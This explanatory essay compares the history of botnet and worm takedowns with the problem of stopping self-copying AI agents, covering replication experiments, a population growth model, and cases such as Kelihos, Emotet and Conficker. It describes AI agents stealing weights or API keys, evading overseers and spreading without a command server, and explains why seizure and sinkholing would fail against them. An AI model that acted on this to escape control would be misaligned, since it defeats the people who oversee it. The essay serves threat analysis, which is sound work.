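# Botnets and rogue AI agents: how far the history of one predicts the difficulty of stopping the other

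## Botnets, self-copying AI agents, and what the comparison is meant to show

A botnet is a network of hijacked devices that carry out its controller's commands. Most are ordinary devices such as home routers, security cameras and office computers, and their owners usually notice nothing. Criminals have run botnets for more than twenty years. Police forces and security companies have fought them for nearly as long and have learned a good deal about what works.

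Since about 2024, people who study AI risk have used experience with botnets to judge how hard it would be to stop AI agents that copy themselves from machine to machine, because such agents have almost no history of their own. (An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop until it reaches some goal.) The comparison became much more common in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents might take over the internet with a persistent botnet.

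The comparison could mislead in at least three ways. A botnet has an operator, a person or group that runs it, updates its software and profits from it, and whom police can arrest; a self-copying AI agent may not. Botnet malware runs on almost any device, while an AI model needs far more hardware. And an AI agent may adapt to defences with no human directing it. It is not obvious whether these differences make AI agents easier or harder to stop than botnets, and they may not all have the same effect.

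### How a botnet works

A botnet typically starts with a program that scans the internet for devices with a known weakness, often a factory password the owner never changed or a flaw the owner never patched. The program breaks in and installs a small piece of malware. If that malware then scans for and infects other devices without human help, it is called a worm. Not every botnet relies on self-copying malware. Some operators send out infected email attachments, and others do all the breaking in from their own server.

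Botnets can grow very fast. Mirai, which hijacked internet-connected devices in 2016, infected more than 65,000 on its first day and peaked at more than 600,000 that November, according to *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), an explainer by the Chinese outlet 字母榜.

An infected device is of little use to the operator until it receives instructions. In the simplest design, the malware contacts a command server, which the operator uses to send instructions. The malware usually contains the server's domain name rather than a fixed IP address, so the operator can move the server without updating the infected devices. In peer-to-peer botnets, each infected device keeps a list of others and passes instructions on to them. The operator signs the instructions with a cryptographic key so that nobody else can issue them.

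The operator can then make money from the botnet. Several hundred thousand cameras sending traffic to one website can knock it offline, and the operator can charge for the attack or demand money to stop it. Bots also send spam and steal information. On 19 March 2026, the US Justice Department announced an action with German and Canadian police against four botnets that had together infected over 3 million devices. According to 字母榜, the operators had sold other criminals access to the devices and used them in hundreds of thousands of attacks.

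Finally, a botnet needs updates. Antivirus companies learn to recognise the malware, owners patch the security hole, or a registrar cancels the domain, and the operator then has to write a new version and push it out to the bots.

Defenders mostly target the link between a botnet's operator and its bots. A takedown is a coordinated action to cut that link by seizing servers or domains, making arrests, or both. Defenders often redirect the infected machines to a sinkhole, a server they run themselves, so that they can count the machines and keep the operator from reaching them. Takedowns work because the command server is a chokepoint, meaning that many machines depend on it and removing it stops or slows them all.

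### What an AI agent would need to live outside its developer's control

A trained AI model is stored as a large file of numbers called its weights. Running the model to produce output is called inference, and it requires a machine with enough memory and processing power to hold the weights and calculate with them. The model also needs a harness, which is software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. Without a harness, a model can write an attack plan but cannot run the commands.

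A replica is a working copy of an AI agent, made by installing its weights and harness on a new machine and starting inference. In laboratory tests reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had agents install replicas on deliberately vulnerable servers. The largest model copied was about 119 gigabytes and ran on two H100 data-centre chips, while smaller models needed one.

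Anyone can download an open-weight model, so a replica can fetch its weights from a public website. A closed model's weights are stored on its developer's servers, and an agent built on one would have to get them past the developer's security.

The last requirement is reaching the next machine, which means finding one that is suitable and vulnerable, breaking in, and moving the files across. Air and colleagues gave their agents the address of each target, and suspect that finding suitable servers in the wild would be the main bottleneck.

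Researchers divide this list in different ways. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, who built the RepliBench tests, divide it into obtaining resources, getting the weights out, installing them on new computers, and staying there for a long time. *A Loss of Control Threat Matrix for Agentic AI*, written from a cybersecurity background, adds earlier stages in which the agent studies its surroundings and evades its overseers. It also distinguishes making any copy from making one that can acquire resources and copy itself further. Only copies that can do this produce a growing population. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, include that requirement in their definition of a population member, so weights moved onto a stolen server don't count until an active system there can help add more members.

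An agent could get around parts of the list. It could steal API keys, the credentials that let a customer use a model over the internet, and run more agents on the developer's own servers at someone else's expense, without moving any weights. But the developer can cancel the keys, so the developer is a chokepoint again. Some machines could also run the model for others. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built an experimental worm, described in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, that ran the model on hijacked machines with graphics processors (GPUs). Weaker devices, such as household gadgets, sent requests to those machines. The weaker devices extended the worm's reach but depended on the GPU machines, which makes each GPU machine a small chokepoint.

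### Three different things people call an AI botnet

The phrase covers at least three situations, and evidence about one often turns up in arguments about another.

A criminal might use AI to run a botnet. The model writes malware, picks targets or handles the extortion emails, while the hijacked devices run ordinary malware as before. Botnet history applies almost directly to this case, because there is still a human operator who wants money and can go to prison.

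A criminal might instead release an AI worm, in which the AI travels with the malware. The worm either carries the model's weights with it or downloads them again on each machine it infects. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes the weights as becoming part of the malware payload. Police could arrest the person who released the worm, but that may not stop it if it can operate without them. If its author keeps a channel for sending it orders, the worm is a botnet with unusually large malware. Air and colleagues think both criminals and state-aligned groups have reasons to release such a worm.

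An AI might also spread on its own initiative, which is what most people mean by a rogue AI agent. Such an agent would face every obstacle an AI worm faces, and more. Air and colleagues note that a rogue frontier system would have to take or recreate its own weights, and that the most capable models may need specialised infrastructure. The agent might get around this by installing a smaller open-weight model instead, but it is unclear whether that model would still pursue the original agent's goals.

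Amodei's warning does not fit neatly into any of the three. A swarm that takes over the internet with a botnet could consist of replicas running on the hijacked machines, which would make the hardware problem severe. It could also run in a data centre and send commands to millions of cameras infected with ordinary malware. The agents would then take the operator's place, and the hardware problem would nearly disappear.

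### Four meanings of "stopping"

"Can we stop it?" is also several questions:

- Halting the spread: no new machines join, or fewer join than leave.
- Halting the harm: the attacks, thefts or other damage end.
- Breaking coordination: the copies can no longer receive orders or act together.
- Removing every copy: nothing is left on any machine.

A botnet can be stopped in one of these senses but not in another. If police seize the command server of a botnet made of cameras, coordination breaks at once and the attacks end because nobody is ordering them, but the malware is still on every camera. If the malware is a worm, it also keeps spreading, so a criminal who regains control gets a larger botnet than the one police cut off. If the police instead do nothing and the manufacturer patches the hole, the spread stops, but the cameras already infected keep attacking. Even cleaning a device can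 be temporary. Mirai was stored only in a device's memory, so restarting the device removed it, but a device that still had its factory password could be reinfected within minutes.

When the news reports that police have "taken down" a botnet, it usually means that they have broken its coordination and, for a while, reduced the harm it does. The harm falls because a bot without orders does very little. Breaking coordination may not reduce the harm from AI agents, because a replica that holds its own instructions and can plan its next step keeps working when it loses contact with the others.

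Air and colleagues write that a self-spreading agent cannot be contained at a single point and that "every copy must be disabled". Taken literally, the second claim holds only if the agent copies itself faster than defenders remove the copies, because a single survivor can then restart the spread. If defenders remove copies faster, the population shrinks towards zero, and they don't have to find every copy at once.

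### A simple growth model

Let N be the number of copies. Let b be the number of new working copies that each existing copy makes per day, and r the rate per day at which copies disappear, whether because defenders find them, an owner wipes the machine or the stolen account runs out. Then N changes at the rate

dN/dt = (b − r)N

The population doubles every ln 2/(b − r) days if b is larger than r, and dies out if r is larger. Crawley and Tanaka use an equation of the same form, in which b is the chance that an attempt to add copies succeeds, times the average number added per success, divided by the time an attempt takes.

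Zhou and Freeman expect that a small AI replicator running on cheap household devices might double in a matter of days. If it doubles every three days when no one is fighting it, b is about 0.23. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for a company to detect an intrusion. If half of all copies disappeared every 10 days, r would be about 0.07, and the population would still grow, doubling every 4.3 days instead of every three. To make the population shrink, defenders would have to cut that 10-day halving time to under three days. The 10-day figure is also too favourable to the defence, because it measures detection rather than removal and because household devices such as television boxes have no security team.

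Nothing grows forever, so the model also needs a ceiling K, the number of machines that are both suitable and reachable. As those machines fill up, new targets become scarce. The usual way to write this is to multiply b by (1 − N/K), and the population then settles at

N = K(1 − r/b)

In the example, that is 70% of all suitable machines. *AgentWorm* (2026) applies the same kind of formula to an attack that spreads between existing AI agents. In its projection, cleaning up 5% of infections in each cycle of interaction is too slow to eliminate the infection, which levels off at roughly 95 to 97% of the agents.

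The model treats b as fixed, which may be wrong for AI. Crawley and Tanaka argue that agents that pool their discoveries get better at breaking in as their numbers rise, so b grows with N. In one of their illustrations, a group of 16 agents dies out, while any group larger than about 463 keeps growing, even though its individual agents are no more capable. The parameters are invented, and nobody has shown that real agents behave this way. If they do, the first few hundred copies matter far more than the model above suggests. That model also leaves out the damage each copy does, so it is only indirectly relevant to halting the harm.

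The three differences act on different terms.

The operator mainly affects r, and having one can both raise and lower it. Arresting the operator or seizing the command server can remove a whole botnet's worth of machines in a day, and a population without an operator can't be removed this way. But the operator also keeps r low by pushing out updates, so losing those updates should raise r. A takedown causes a huge spike in r if N counts machines that can still receive orders, but may barely change r if N counts infected machines.

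Hardware requirements lower both the replication rate, b, and the number of usable machines, K. Air and colleagues measured 30 to 60 minutes per replication when the target was already known, and searching for the next GPU server would lower b further. K is smaller because few machines exposed to the internet have suitable GPUs.

Adaptation affects how r changes over time. If malware doesn't change, r tends to rise as defenders learn to recognise it, while patches reduce b and K. Guan and colleagues observe that patching the fixed set of flaws a worm exploits has so far been enough to interrupt its spread. A worm that works out a new attack for each target might keep b and K from falling, and one that also learns to hide might keep r from rising at all.

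This means a difference between a botnet and an AI agent population (many replicas running at once with no human directing them) matters to the analogy only if it changes b, r or K. Many striking differences change none of them. For example, an AI agent can discuss philosophy and a hijacked camera can't, but that alone doesn't affect how hard either is to stop. The same fluency would matter if it let the agent persuade an employee to reveal a password, because that would raise b.

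## What happened when police arrested botnet operators or seized their servers

A self-copying AI agent may have no operator to arrest, but this only matters much if arrests ended past botnets. Some takedowns since 2008 included an arrest and others did not, so there is a fair amount of evidence on this.

### Four ways to attack a botnet

An arrest removes the person who writes the updates and rebuilds the network after a setback, but it leaves the machines infected. It is also the only method that requires police to know who the operator is, and the operator has to be in a country that will make the arrest.

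Police can seize a botnet's servers or domains without knowing who runs it, as long as they have the addresses. They confiscate the command servers, or a court orders the hosting company to disconnect them and the registrar to hand over the domains that the malware contacts. In 2011 US prosecutors got such orders against a botnet called Coreflood by suing 13 unidentified "John Does". A few servers can control a huge number of bots. In June 2026 the Dutch cyber security centre (NCSC, 2026) announced that action against 200 servers had taken a botnet of at least 17 million devices offline. The case began with a tip from a security researcher.

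Once defenders control a domain, they can point it at a sinkhole. Peer-to-peer botnets are harder to sinkhole. *Farewell to Kelihos and ZOMBIE SPIDER*, by CrowdStrike, a security company that helped take down the Kelihos botnet, explains how it could be done there. Each Kelihos bot merged its list of peers with any list that another bot sent. The operator had signed the list of his own servers, but nobody signed the peer lists, so defenders could send false ones, which the bots spread among themselves until they could no longer reach the operator. CrowdStrike's *Inside the Takedown of ZOMBIE SPIDER and the Kelihos Botnet* calls this peer list poisoning. Defenders can sinkhole a botnet without identifying its operator, but the machines stay infected. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) describes computers infected with the Conficker worm that were still contacting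 its sinkhole years later.

Finally, defenders can use the botnet's own update channel to send an uninstaller that makes the malware delete itself. This is the only one of the four methods that cleans machines in bulk. Defenders don't need to know who the operator is, but they need control of the channel, which can require the operator's cryptographic key as well as the servers. Kelihos bots, for example, installed programs only from links that the operator had signed.

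### Kelihos, the best case for arrests

Peter Levashov, a Russian, ran the Kelihos botnet mainly to send spam. Researchers dismantled its predecessor, Waledac, in 2010, and the first version of Kelihos appeared three months later. Microsoft and Kaspersky took over that version in September 2011. Tillmann Werner of CrowdStrike said in a news report carried by Vulners that it had infected more than 50,000 machines, and that a second version appeared within three weeks and had about 120,000. After defenders took down the second version in early 2012, a third was running within 20 minutes.

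Estimates of the two versions' sizes differ, but in both the second was larger. The Register's *Staggering Kelihos zombie army smacked down AGAIN* (2012) gives 109,000 machines for the second version and describes it as three times the size of the first. According to Sophos (2012), the operators recovered easily because they abandoned the captured bots and paid other criminals to install nearly identical malware on new machines. Another takedown attempt failed in 2013, and the fifth version ran from that summer until 2017.

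Spanish police arrested Levashov in Barcelona on 7 April 2017, according to the US Department of Justice, and the takeover of the Kelihos botnet began the next day. *Justice Department Announces Actions to Dismantle Kelihos Botnet* describes court orders that let the government run substitute servers and block any commands the operator might send to regain control. *Kelihos.E Botnet* (2017), by Shadowserver, a non-profit that ran the sinkholes, reports that police captured the entire peer-to-peer network and that 45,983 distinct bots checked in within five days. Twenty months later, CrowdStrike still described this fifth version of Kelihos as the last.

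The takedowns of Levashov's botnet come close to a controlled comparison, because the operator stayed the same, the malware changed only gradually, and only the takedown with an arrest lasted. The comparison is imperfect because the 2017 operation was also very thorough and included the backend servers and backup domains. But the earlier takedowns had also cut off most of the bots, and they failed because Levashov was free to get new ones. After the 2012 takedown, Preuss, a researcher at Kaspersky, told Threatpost that sinkholing only delays criminals and that ending a botnet requires arrests.

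### Cases that don't fit

GameOver Zeus is the best example of a botnet that was stopped without its operator's arrest. It stole banking passwords, spread ransomware and had infected between 500,000 and a million computers. In June 2014 the FBI and its partners put false entries in the lists that infected computers used to find each other, seized servers and blocked the botnet's backup domains. US prosecutors also named the operator, Evgeniy Bogachev, but he was in Russia, and a $3 million reward did not lead to his arrest. Criminals released a modified version that July, without the peer-to-peer network, and it stayed far smaller. A year after the takedown the original botnet had not recovered. Naming Bogachev may have helped by giving him a reason not to rebuild.

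The takedown of Emotet, a botnet that delivered other criminals' malware, had mixed results. In January 2021 police in several countries took over its servers, and Ukrainian police arrested two people who helped run them. Other members of the crew stayed free. Emotet had infected about 1.6 million computers, and police used its update channel to send out a file that removed the malware that April. The crew still had the source code and help from other criminals, and in November 2021 Emotet returned, installed through machines that another botnet, TrickBot, already controlled. By March 2022 it had around 130,000 bots, perhaps a tenth of its old size.

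Police caught the creators of the Mirai botnet too late to stop its code from spreading. One of them published the source code on a hacking forum on 30 September 2016. *Booting the Booters*, by Collier, Thomas and colleagues, says he apparently did so because he feared arrest and wanted an excuse for having a copy. Three weeks later, a Mirai botnet attacked the internet company Dyn and cut off access to Twitter, Netflix and other sites. Mirai peaked in November. A US court sentenced its three creators in September 2018, but other criminals were still building on their code years later, including the people behind Aisuru, one of the botnets that police targeted in March 2026.

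Of these cases, Mirai is the closest to an AI worm built on an open-weight model. Much of what someone needs to copy such a worm would be public from the first day. Arresting the worm's author might prevent improvements to that worm, but it wouldn't stop someone else from building another.

### The takedowns of 2025 and 2026

Operation Endgame is a series of police actions, coordinated from Europe, against malware that gives criminals initial access to victims' computers. Fortune (2024) reported that in the opening phase, in May 2024, police arrested four people, took down more than 100 servers and took control of over 2,000 domains.

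A year later police took down some 300 more servers and issued 20 arrest warrants. Securing Industry's *Operation ENDGAME cracks down on ransomware* describes the targets as new variants and successor groups that had re-emerged since 2024. Bumblebee and Trickbot were targets in both years, according to Hackread's *Operation Endgame Disrupts SocGholish Malware Infrastructure* for 2024 and Riehle's (2025) *Operation ENDGAME Targets Initial Access Malware* for 2025. Riehle also lists Qakbot, which the FBI had taken over in August 2023, when it had about 700,000 infected computers. The FBI pushed out an uninstaller but announced no arrests.

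The operation has continued roughly every six months. In November 2025 police took down or disrupted more than 1,025 servers and arrested one suspect, according to National Technology News' *Europol leads global strike on cybercrime networks*. The latest phase, in June 2026, hit three more malware services. *Europol, Microsoft, And Industry Partners Recover 27 Million Stolen Credentials* (Witts, 2026) reports over 300 seized servers and more than €41 million in frozen cryptocurrency. The police are mostly targeting infrastructure, and they evidently expect to keep doing so.

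The botnets built on TV boxes, routers and similar devices have a shorter history. The March 2026 action targeted four of them, Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad. Kimwolf had spread fast because it could reach devices behind a home network's protection. The security firm Synthient slowed it somewhat by publishing the weakness on 2 January, but KrebsOnSecurity (2026), journalist Brian Krebs's site, reports that several other botnets then copied the method and competed for the same devices.

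On 20 May, two months after the seizures, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old Ottawa man on suspicion of building and running Kimwolf. He faces charges in Canada and the United States. If he is guilty, his arrest should make Kimwolf harder to revive, but the people who copied its method can continue without him.

### Studies that compare arrests with seizures

Individual cases are easy to pick selectively, so studies that measured many takedowns in the same way are useful. *Analyzing and Modeling Longitudinal Security Data* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 2015) examined 12 takedowns. It used a decade of messages to a spam trap, a domain whose email addresses nobody had ever published, so anything sent there was spam. From these messages, it estimated the share of internet customers' addresses sending spam each week. A regression predicted each week's share from the previous week's and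 from factors such as national income, then estimated how far the share departed from that prediction after each takedown.

| Takedown | Method | Change in first week | Change after six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bredolab (2010) | Seizure and arrest | −11.8% | −17.2% |
| Rustock (2011) | Seizure | −20.2% | −13.9% |
| Waledac (2010) | Communications cut | Not significant | −3.5% |
| Spamit.com (2010) | Closed by its owners | Not significant | +6.1% |
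| Hermes-Carberp (2012) | Arrest | +21.4% | +9.0% |
| Coreflood (2011) | Communications cut | −7.3% | +13.8% |
| Kelihos, second version (2012) | Communications cut | Not significant | +30.1% |
| Kelihos, first version (2011) | Communications cut | +6.4% | +31.6% |
| Mariposa (2009) | Takeover of command servers | +35.8% | +34.8% |
| McColo (2008) | Communications cut | −17.4% | +44.6% |
| Grum (2012) | Communications cut | −11.3% | +49.4% |
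| Virut (2013) | Communications cut | −21.7% | +113.8% |

Only three takedowns were followed by less spam six weeks later, including both in which police confiscated servers. The only arrest without a seizure was followed by more spam, as were six of the seven takedowns that cut a botnet's communications but left the equipment and the operator alone.

The apparent advantage of seizures rests on only two seizures and one arrest. Some of the takedowns also came so close together that the model could not separate their effects. The study measured total spam worldwide rather than spam from the targeted botnet, so a takedown could shut down its botnet and still appear in this table as a failure. It is hard to believe that taking down Virut doubled the world's spam. More likely, something else was growing at the time, or customers moved to other spammers.

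Ife, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Marked for Disruption*, avoided this problem by following particular malware. They had a year of download records from 12 million users of Symantec's security software, covering three operations that police targeted in late 2015:

- Dridex: police arrested one operator and sinkholed its servers for 60 days. Its download activity grew throughout the sinkhole and until the end of February 2016, then declined for unknown reasons.
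- Dorkbot: a sinkhole and seizure produced a sharp but brief drop, with no visible long-term effect.
- Dyre: Russian police arrested suspects and seized equipment in Moscow. Activity of Upatre, the program that installed Dyre, fell quickly, but from April 2016 it was using new servers and computer-generated domain names.

Arresting one crew member did not stop Dridex, and seizing Dorkbot's servers did not stop that botnet either. However, the records cover only the servers that delivered the malware, and Ife and colleagues acknowledge that the Dridex sinkhole may have targeted other servers.

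The remaining studies concern booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks for a few dollars a month. Some use botnets, but many bounce traffic off misconfigured servers instead, so these studies are less direct evidence about botnets. However, booter attacks can be counted week by week. Collier and colleagues counted them using decoy servers and fitted a regression to the weekly totals from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for the upward trend and school holidays.

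In December 2018 the FBI seized 15 booter domains and announced three arrests. Attacks then ran about 32% below the expected level for 10 weeks. After police took down a single large booter, Webstresser, and arrested its alleged administrators, attacks fell by 21% for three weeks. They fell by 24%, also for three weeks, after the sentencing of a man involved in another booter, vDOS. After the Mirai sentencing, attacks fell by 40% for eight weeks, but other disruptions happened at about the same time, and the effect varied a lot between countries. Collier and colleagues conclude that court cases have no consistent effect and that wide takedowns work best. They leave open whether a takedown needs arrests to be effective, but note that an arrested operator can't start again the next day.

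Some operators can restore a service after police seize it, and some prepare to do so. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Wichtlhuber and colleagues, 2019) found that one booter, a website that sells denial-of-service attacks, was back among the world's million most popular websites three days after its seizure in December 2018. It used a domain registered in June 2018.

The FBI tried again on a larger scale in December 2022, seizing the domains of 48 booters while police arrested seven people. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues found in *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) that 25 of the booters returned, half of those within 19 hours. In a second wave in May 2023, police seized 11 booters, nine of them for the second time, and all 11 came back. Visits to the revived sites were 80 to 90% lower than before. Worldwide attacks fell by 20 to 40% after the first wave and hardly at all after the second, and the overall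 effect lasted at most about six weeks.

Vu and colleagues also explain that single arrests often do little in this market because they help competitors. When police arrest one booter operator, the customers go elsewhere and total attacks recover, even if that operator never works again. A rogue AI agent population has no customers to pass on to a competitor, so studies of total spam or total attacks may understate how much destroying one such population would help.

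### What the missing operator costs defenders

This evidence can be read to mean that defenders would lose little if a botnet had no operator to arrest. Three of the four methods don't require identifying a person. Seizures did at least as well as arrests in the statistics, and GameOver Zeus stayed down while Bogachev remained free. On this reading, police would have to rely on seizing servers and getting court orders, which is mostly how they fight botnets already.

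The opposite reading is that seizing servers stops a botnet for only weeks, while arresting its operators stops it for years. Kelihos survived every takedown until its operator, Levashov, was in custody, and Emotet returned because part of its crew was still free. If lasting success requires an arrest, then a population of rogue AI agents with no operator to arrest can be reduced but not eliminated.

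The second reading explains Kelihos better, but it is harder to apply to AI. Levashov's arrest had a lasting effect because it removed the person who kept rebuilding the botnet from outside. An AI agent population without an operator has no such person. If defenders removed every copy, nobody would be left to start again, unless the necessary software were public, as Mirai's was. But a capable replica might rebuild the population itself, so any surviving copy could do what Levashov did, and there may be thousands of them. How much it matters that there is no operator to arrest therefore depends largely on how well replicas can recover and adapt on their own.

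The more optimistic reading also assumes that rogue agents would have servers like the ones police seized. A botnet has a command server and an update channel because its operator wants to send it orders. Replicas that act on their own instructions may have neither. Seizure, sinkholing and the uninstaller would then all fail, even though none of them requires identifying a person. Losing these methods would probably be worse than losing the ability to arrest an operator, because defenders would have to remove copies machine by machine.

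If the replicas all relied on one message board to coordinate, or one website to fetch their weights, police could seize it without knowing who, if anyone, had released the agents.

### What else an operator gives defenders

Operators make mistakes, often for human reasons such as anger. Krebs publicly named the Kimwolf suspect in February 2026, after the man had, according to KrebsOnSecurity, begun a harassment campaign against him and a security researcher. Vu and colleagues mention a booter operator who was arrested in 2018 after investigators linked his account at the web company Cloudflare to his Google account. An AI agent could also make technical mistakes, but it is less likely to be caught because it acted out of anger.

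Operators also keep records because they have customers. In 2024 police seized a database from the operator of SmokeLoader, who sold access to infected computers. ITPro's *Seized database helps Europol snare botnet customers in ‘Operation Endgame’ follow-up sting* reports that police used it to identify his customers and arrested some of them.

Police can make deals with the people they catch. Mirai's creators avoided prison because they helped investigators identify other suspects and helped companies deal with attacks. Sometimes a conversation is enough, without an arrest. In October 2016 HackForums, then a major marketplace for booters, closed its booter section after an FBI agent spoke to its owner on the phone. Collier and colleagues found that attacks then stayed about 30% below the expected level for 13 weeks, longer than after any of the police takedowns they studied. An AI agent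 could also talk to police, but a plea deal works because the prosecutor can threaten something the defendant wants to avoid, and it isn't clear what that would be for an agent with thousands of copies.

Deterrence is harder to judge. Booter operators interviewed in 2014 were not worried about the police, and the Kelihos operators apparently did nothing to protect their botnet against either of its first two takedowns. Punishments have also been fairly mild. US prosecutors asked for at least 12 years for Levashov, the creator of Kelihos, but the judge sentenced him to the 33 months he had already served, according to The Record's *Kelihos botnet creator sentenced to time served*. But 23 of the 48 booters seized in December 2022 did not come back, and users became more nervous.

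Cheap warnings may reduce attacks more than harsh sentences do. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts telling people who searched for booters, which are services that sell denial-of-service attacks, that such attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing, while those on American targets kept rising. A similar warning could also discourage someone from releasing an AI worm, but it would not stop one already spreading.

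Police action can also make attacks worse, because botnet operators are people who react to it. Mirai's creators seem to have released its source code because they feared arrest. After Dutch police led the action against Webstresser, attacks on targets in the Netherlands rose to more than double the expected level for four weeks, probably in revenge.

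## Worms that spread without an operator, or outlived one

Some worms never had an operator because they had no way to receive instructions after release. Others had an operator but later lost contact. These worms are the closest malware has come to a population of AI agents with nobody in charge.

### The Morris worm and Slammer

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm that spread through flaws in Unix programs and by guessing passwords. By a common estimate it reached about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet. It was not designed to do damage, but Morris misjudged how often it should copy itself. He worried that administrators would fake the sign that a machine was already infected to keep the worm out, so he made it install another copy one time in seven even when it found that sign. Copies piled up until the machines became unusable.

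Morris had no way to send commands to the worm. A friend posted an anonymous message explaining how to stop it, but the network was so clogged that few people saw it in time. The outbreak ended within days because university programmers analyzed the worm's code and shared fixes, and because administrators could easily tell which machines to clean. A court convicted Morris in 1990, far too late to help stop the worm.

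Slammer had no channel for orders either, and nobody has identified its author. It began spreading shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and that the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes. The San Diego Supercomputer Center put the number infected at more than 75,000. At the initial rate, one infected machine would become 75,000 in under two and a half minutes. Slammer took longer because its own traffic filled the networks it used.

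Slammer stopped spreading because it ran out of machines to infect. *Inside the Slammer Worm*, a later article by Moore, Paxson and colleagues, calls the human response ineffective, since the worm had spread before anyone could act. Cleaning up afterwards was fairly easy. Network operators blocked the port that Slammer used. Administrators restarted their machines, which removed the worm because it existed only in memory, and then installed a patch that Microsoft had published six months earlier.

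Both worms were very noisy, which helps explain why they were so short-lived. Conficker was much quieter.

### Conficker while its author was updating it

Conficker is the best test of what an operator contributes, because its author improved it for almost five months and then stopped. The fullest account of those months is *Conficker Working Group* (2011), which the consultancy The Rendon Group wrote for the US Department of Homeland Security after interviewing 15 of the defenders. The defenders also reviewed the draft, so its favourable verdict on their work partly reflects their own opinion. The report refers to a single author, though nobody knows whether there was only one.

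On 23 October 2008, Microsoft published an emergency patch for a flaw that let attackers run code on a Windows machine over the network without a password. The worm Conficker A appeared four weeks later. On 20 November, monitoring equipment at the research institute SRI International was recording about 3,000 infected machines an hour trying to break in, barely more than usual. By nine the next morning, it was recording 115,000 an hour. Two months later, about 30% of Windows machines still lacked the patch.

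Each machine infected with Conficker calculated a new list of 250 domain names every day and tried to contact them for instructions. The author could calculate the same list in advance and needed to register only one of the names, so a registrar could not cut off the botnet by cancelling a single domain. Once researchers had taken the code apart, they could also calculate the lists in advance, but defenders had to block all 250 names every day. They couldn't take over the botnet by registering a name themselves, because the author had protected its instructions with encryption.

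Conficker B followed on 29 December. It could also spread through USB drives and by guessing weak passwords, and it disabled antivirus software. The author was evidently watching the defenders. Conficker A had relied on an outside website for a file that matched internet addresses to countries, and after security researchers cut off access to it, Conficker B came with the file built in.

At first, researchers paid to register Conficker's domains one by one. Defenders had tried this in 2008 against Srizbi, a spam botnet, but the company doing it ran short of money after about two weeks and the operators regained control. This time ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, waived its fees. Microsoft, domain registries, antivirus companies and academics formed the Conficker Working Group, which went public on 12 February 2009. By then it had registered every Conficker domain for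 the next 10 days and was redirecting traffic from infected machines to sinkholes.

Four days later a new version, B++, appeared. It could receive new code without contacting any domain. Conficker C followed, and from 1 April it would generate 50,000 domain names a day under more than 110 top-level domains, most of them national ones such as Honduras's .hn. The Working Group had less than three weeks to get help from registries in over 100 countries, and some registries said they would need a court order.

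The larger list also made it harder for the worm's author to reach infected machines. Each machine tried only 500 of the 50,000 names per day, so a single domain that the defenders missed would have reached about 1% of the machines that day. Some defenders thought the list was a decoy to waste their time and worried more about Conficker C's peer-to-peer update channel.

The Working Group failed to register two of the older versions' domains, on 10 and 17 March, which helped Conficker's author upgrade nearly a million machines to Conficker C. On 1 April the group blocked all the new domains and nothing happened. But on 7 April the author used the peer-to-peer channel to send out Conficker E, which installed Waledac, the spam program that preceded Kelihos, and a fake antivirus product that cost $50 to $100. Conficker E deleted itself on 3 May but left the peer-to-peer network in place, according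 to ICANN's *Conficker Summary and Review*.

No further version appeared. The defenders had cut the author off from most of the machines infected with Conficker A and B, but not from those with C. Nobody knows why the author stopped. The publicity may have frightened the author, or the fake antivirus product may have earned enough money.

### What happened after the last update

Conficker kept spreading after its last update. In May 2009 the security company Symantec estimated that it was infecting 50,000 machines a day, some of them for the second time. Asghari and colleagues analysed sinkhole records from February 2009 to September 2014 and found that infections in a typical country peaked around the end of 2010, about 20 months after that update. They attribute the peak to the worm running out of unprotected machines. Infections were already declining when police arrested several people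 linked to the fake antivirus business in mid-2011.

Comparing versions of Conficker shows how much self-copying helped the worm persist. Conficker C could not infect new machines, and the number of internet addresses with it fell from over a million in April 2009 to between 300,000 and 400,000 that December. Conficker A and B, which could still spread, levelled off at about 6 million addresses. Owners may have cleaned up Conficker C faster because of the publicity, but a large part of the difference is probably due to cleaned machines being reinfected with the older versions.

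These figures are rough because a sinkhole records internet addresses, and one machine can use many. German providers typically changed a customer's address every 24 hours, while a Dutch customer might keep the same one for months. Asghari and colleagues therefore counted the addresses active in an average hour. This count misses many machines but allows a fair comparison of how fast the numbers fell.

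After the peak, the number of infections in each country roughly followed the curve

N(t) = H e^(−γt)

where H is the number at the peak, t is the number of weeks since then, and γ is the rate of decline. The median γ was 0.009, which means that infections fell by 37% a year and halved about every 18 months. The slowest countries managed about 23% a year and the fastest more than 50%. In the terms of the growth model, γ is r − b, the rate at which machines were lost minus the rate at which the worm gained new ones.

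Worldwide counts also show a slow decline, although they don't all measure the same thing:

- December 2009: DiMino (2009), in *Conficker may be forgotten, but it's not gone*, describes a botnet of 6.5 million nodes.
- 2011: SecurityWeek reported at least 4 million addresses a day, and estimated that they represented about 2 million computers.
- 2014: Asghari and colleagues put the number of infected machines at nearly a million.
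- 2015: DomainTools reported more than 700,000 addresses.

The most recent worldwide figure is from 2017, when the security company Trend Micro counted over 2.5 million infections, according to CyberScoop's *Conficker worm still spreading despite being nearly 10 years old* (2017). That is one company's total for a whole year, so it does not mean the worm had started growing again.

If infections fell by 37% a year, it would take about 30 years to go from a million to one. It may take even longer, because the machines that are easiest to clean tend to be cleaned first.

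### Why cleanup campaigns made so little difference

Germany, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Ireland and the Netherlands tried to speed this up with national programmes that collected data on infected machines and passed it to internet providers, who were supposed to warn their customers. The German programme also offered free removal tools and a call centre.

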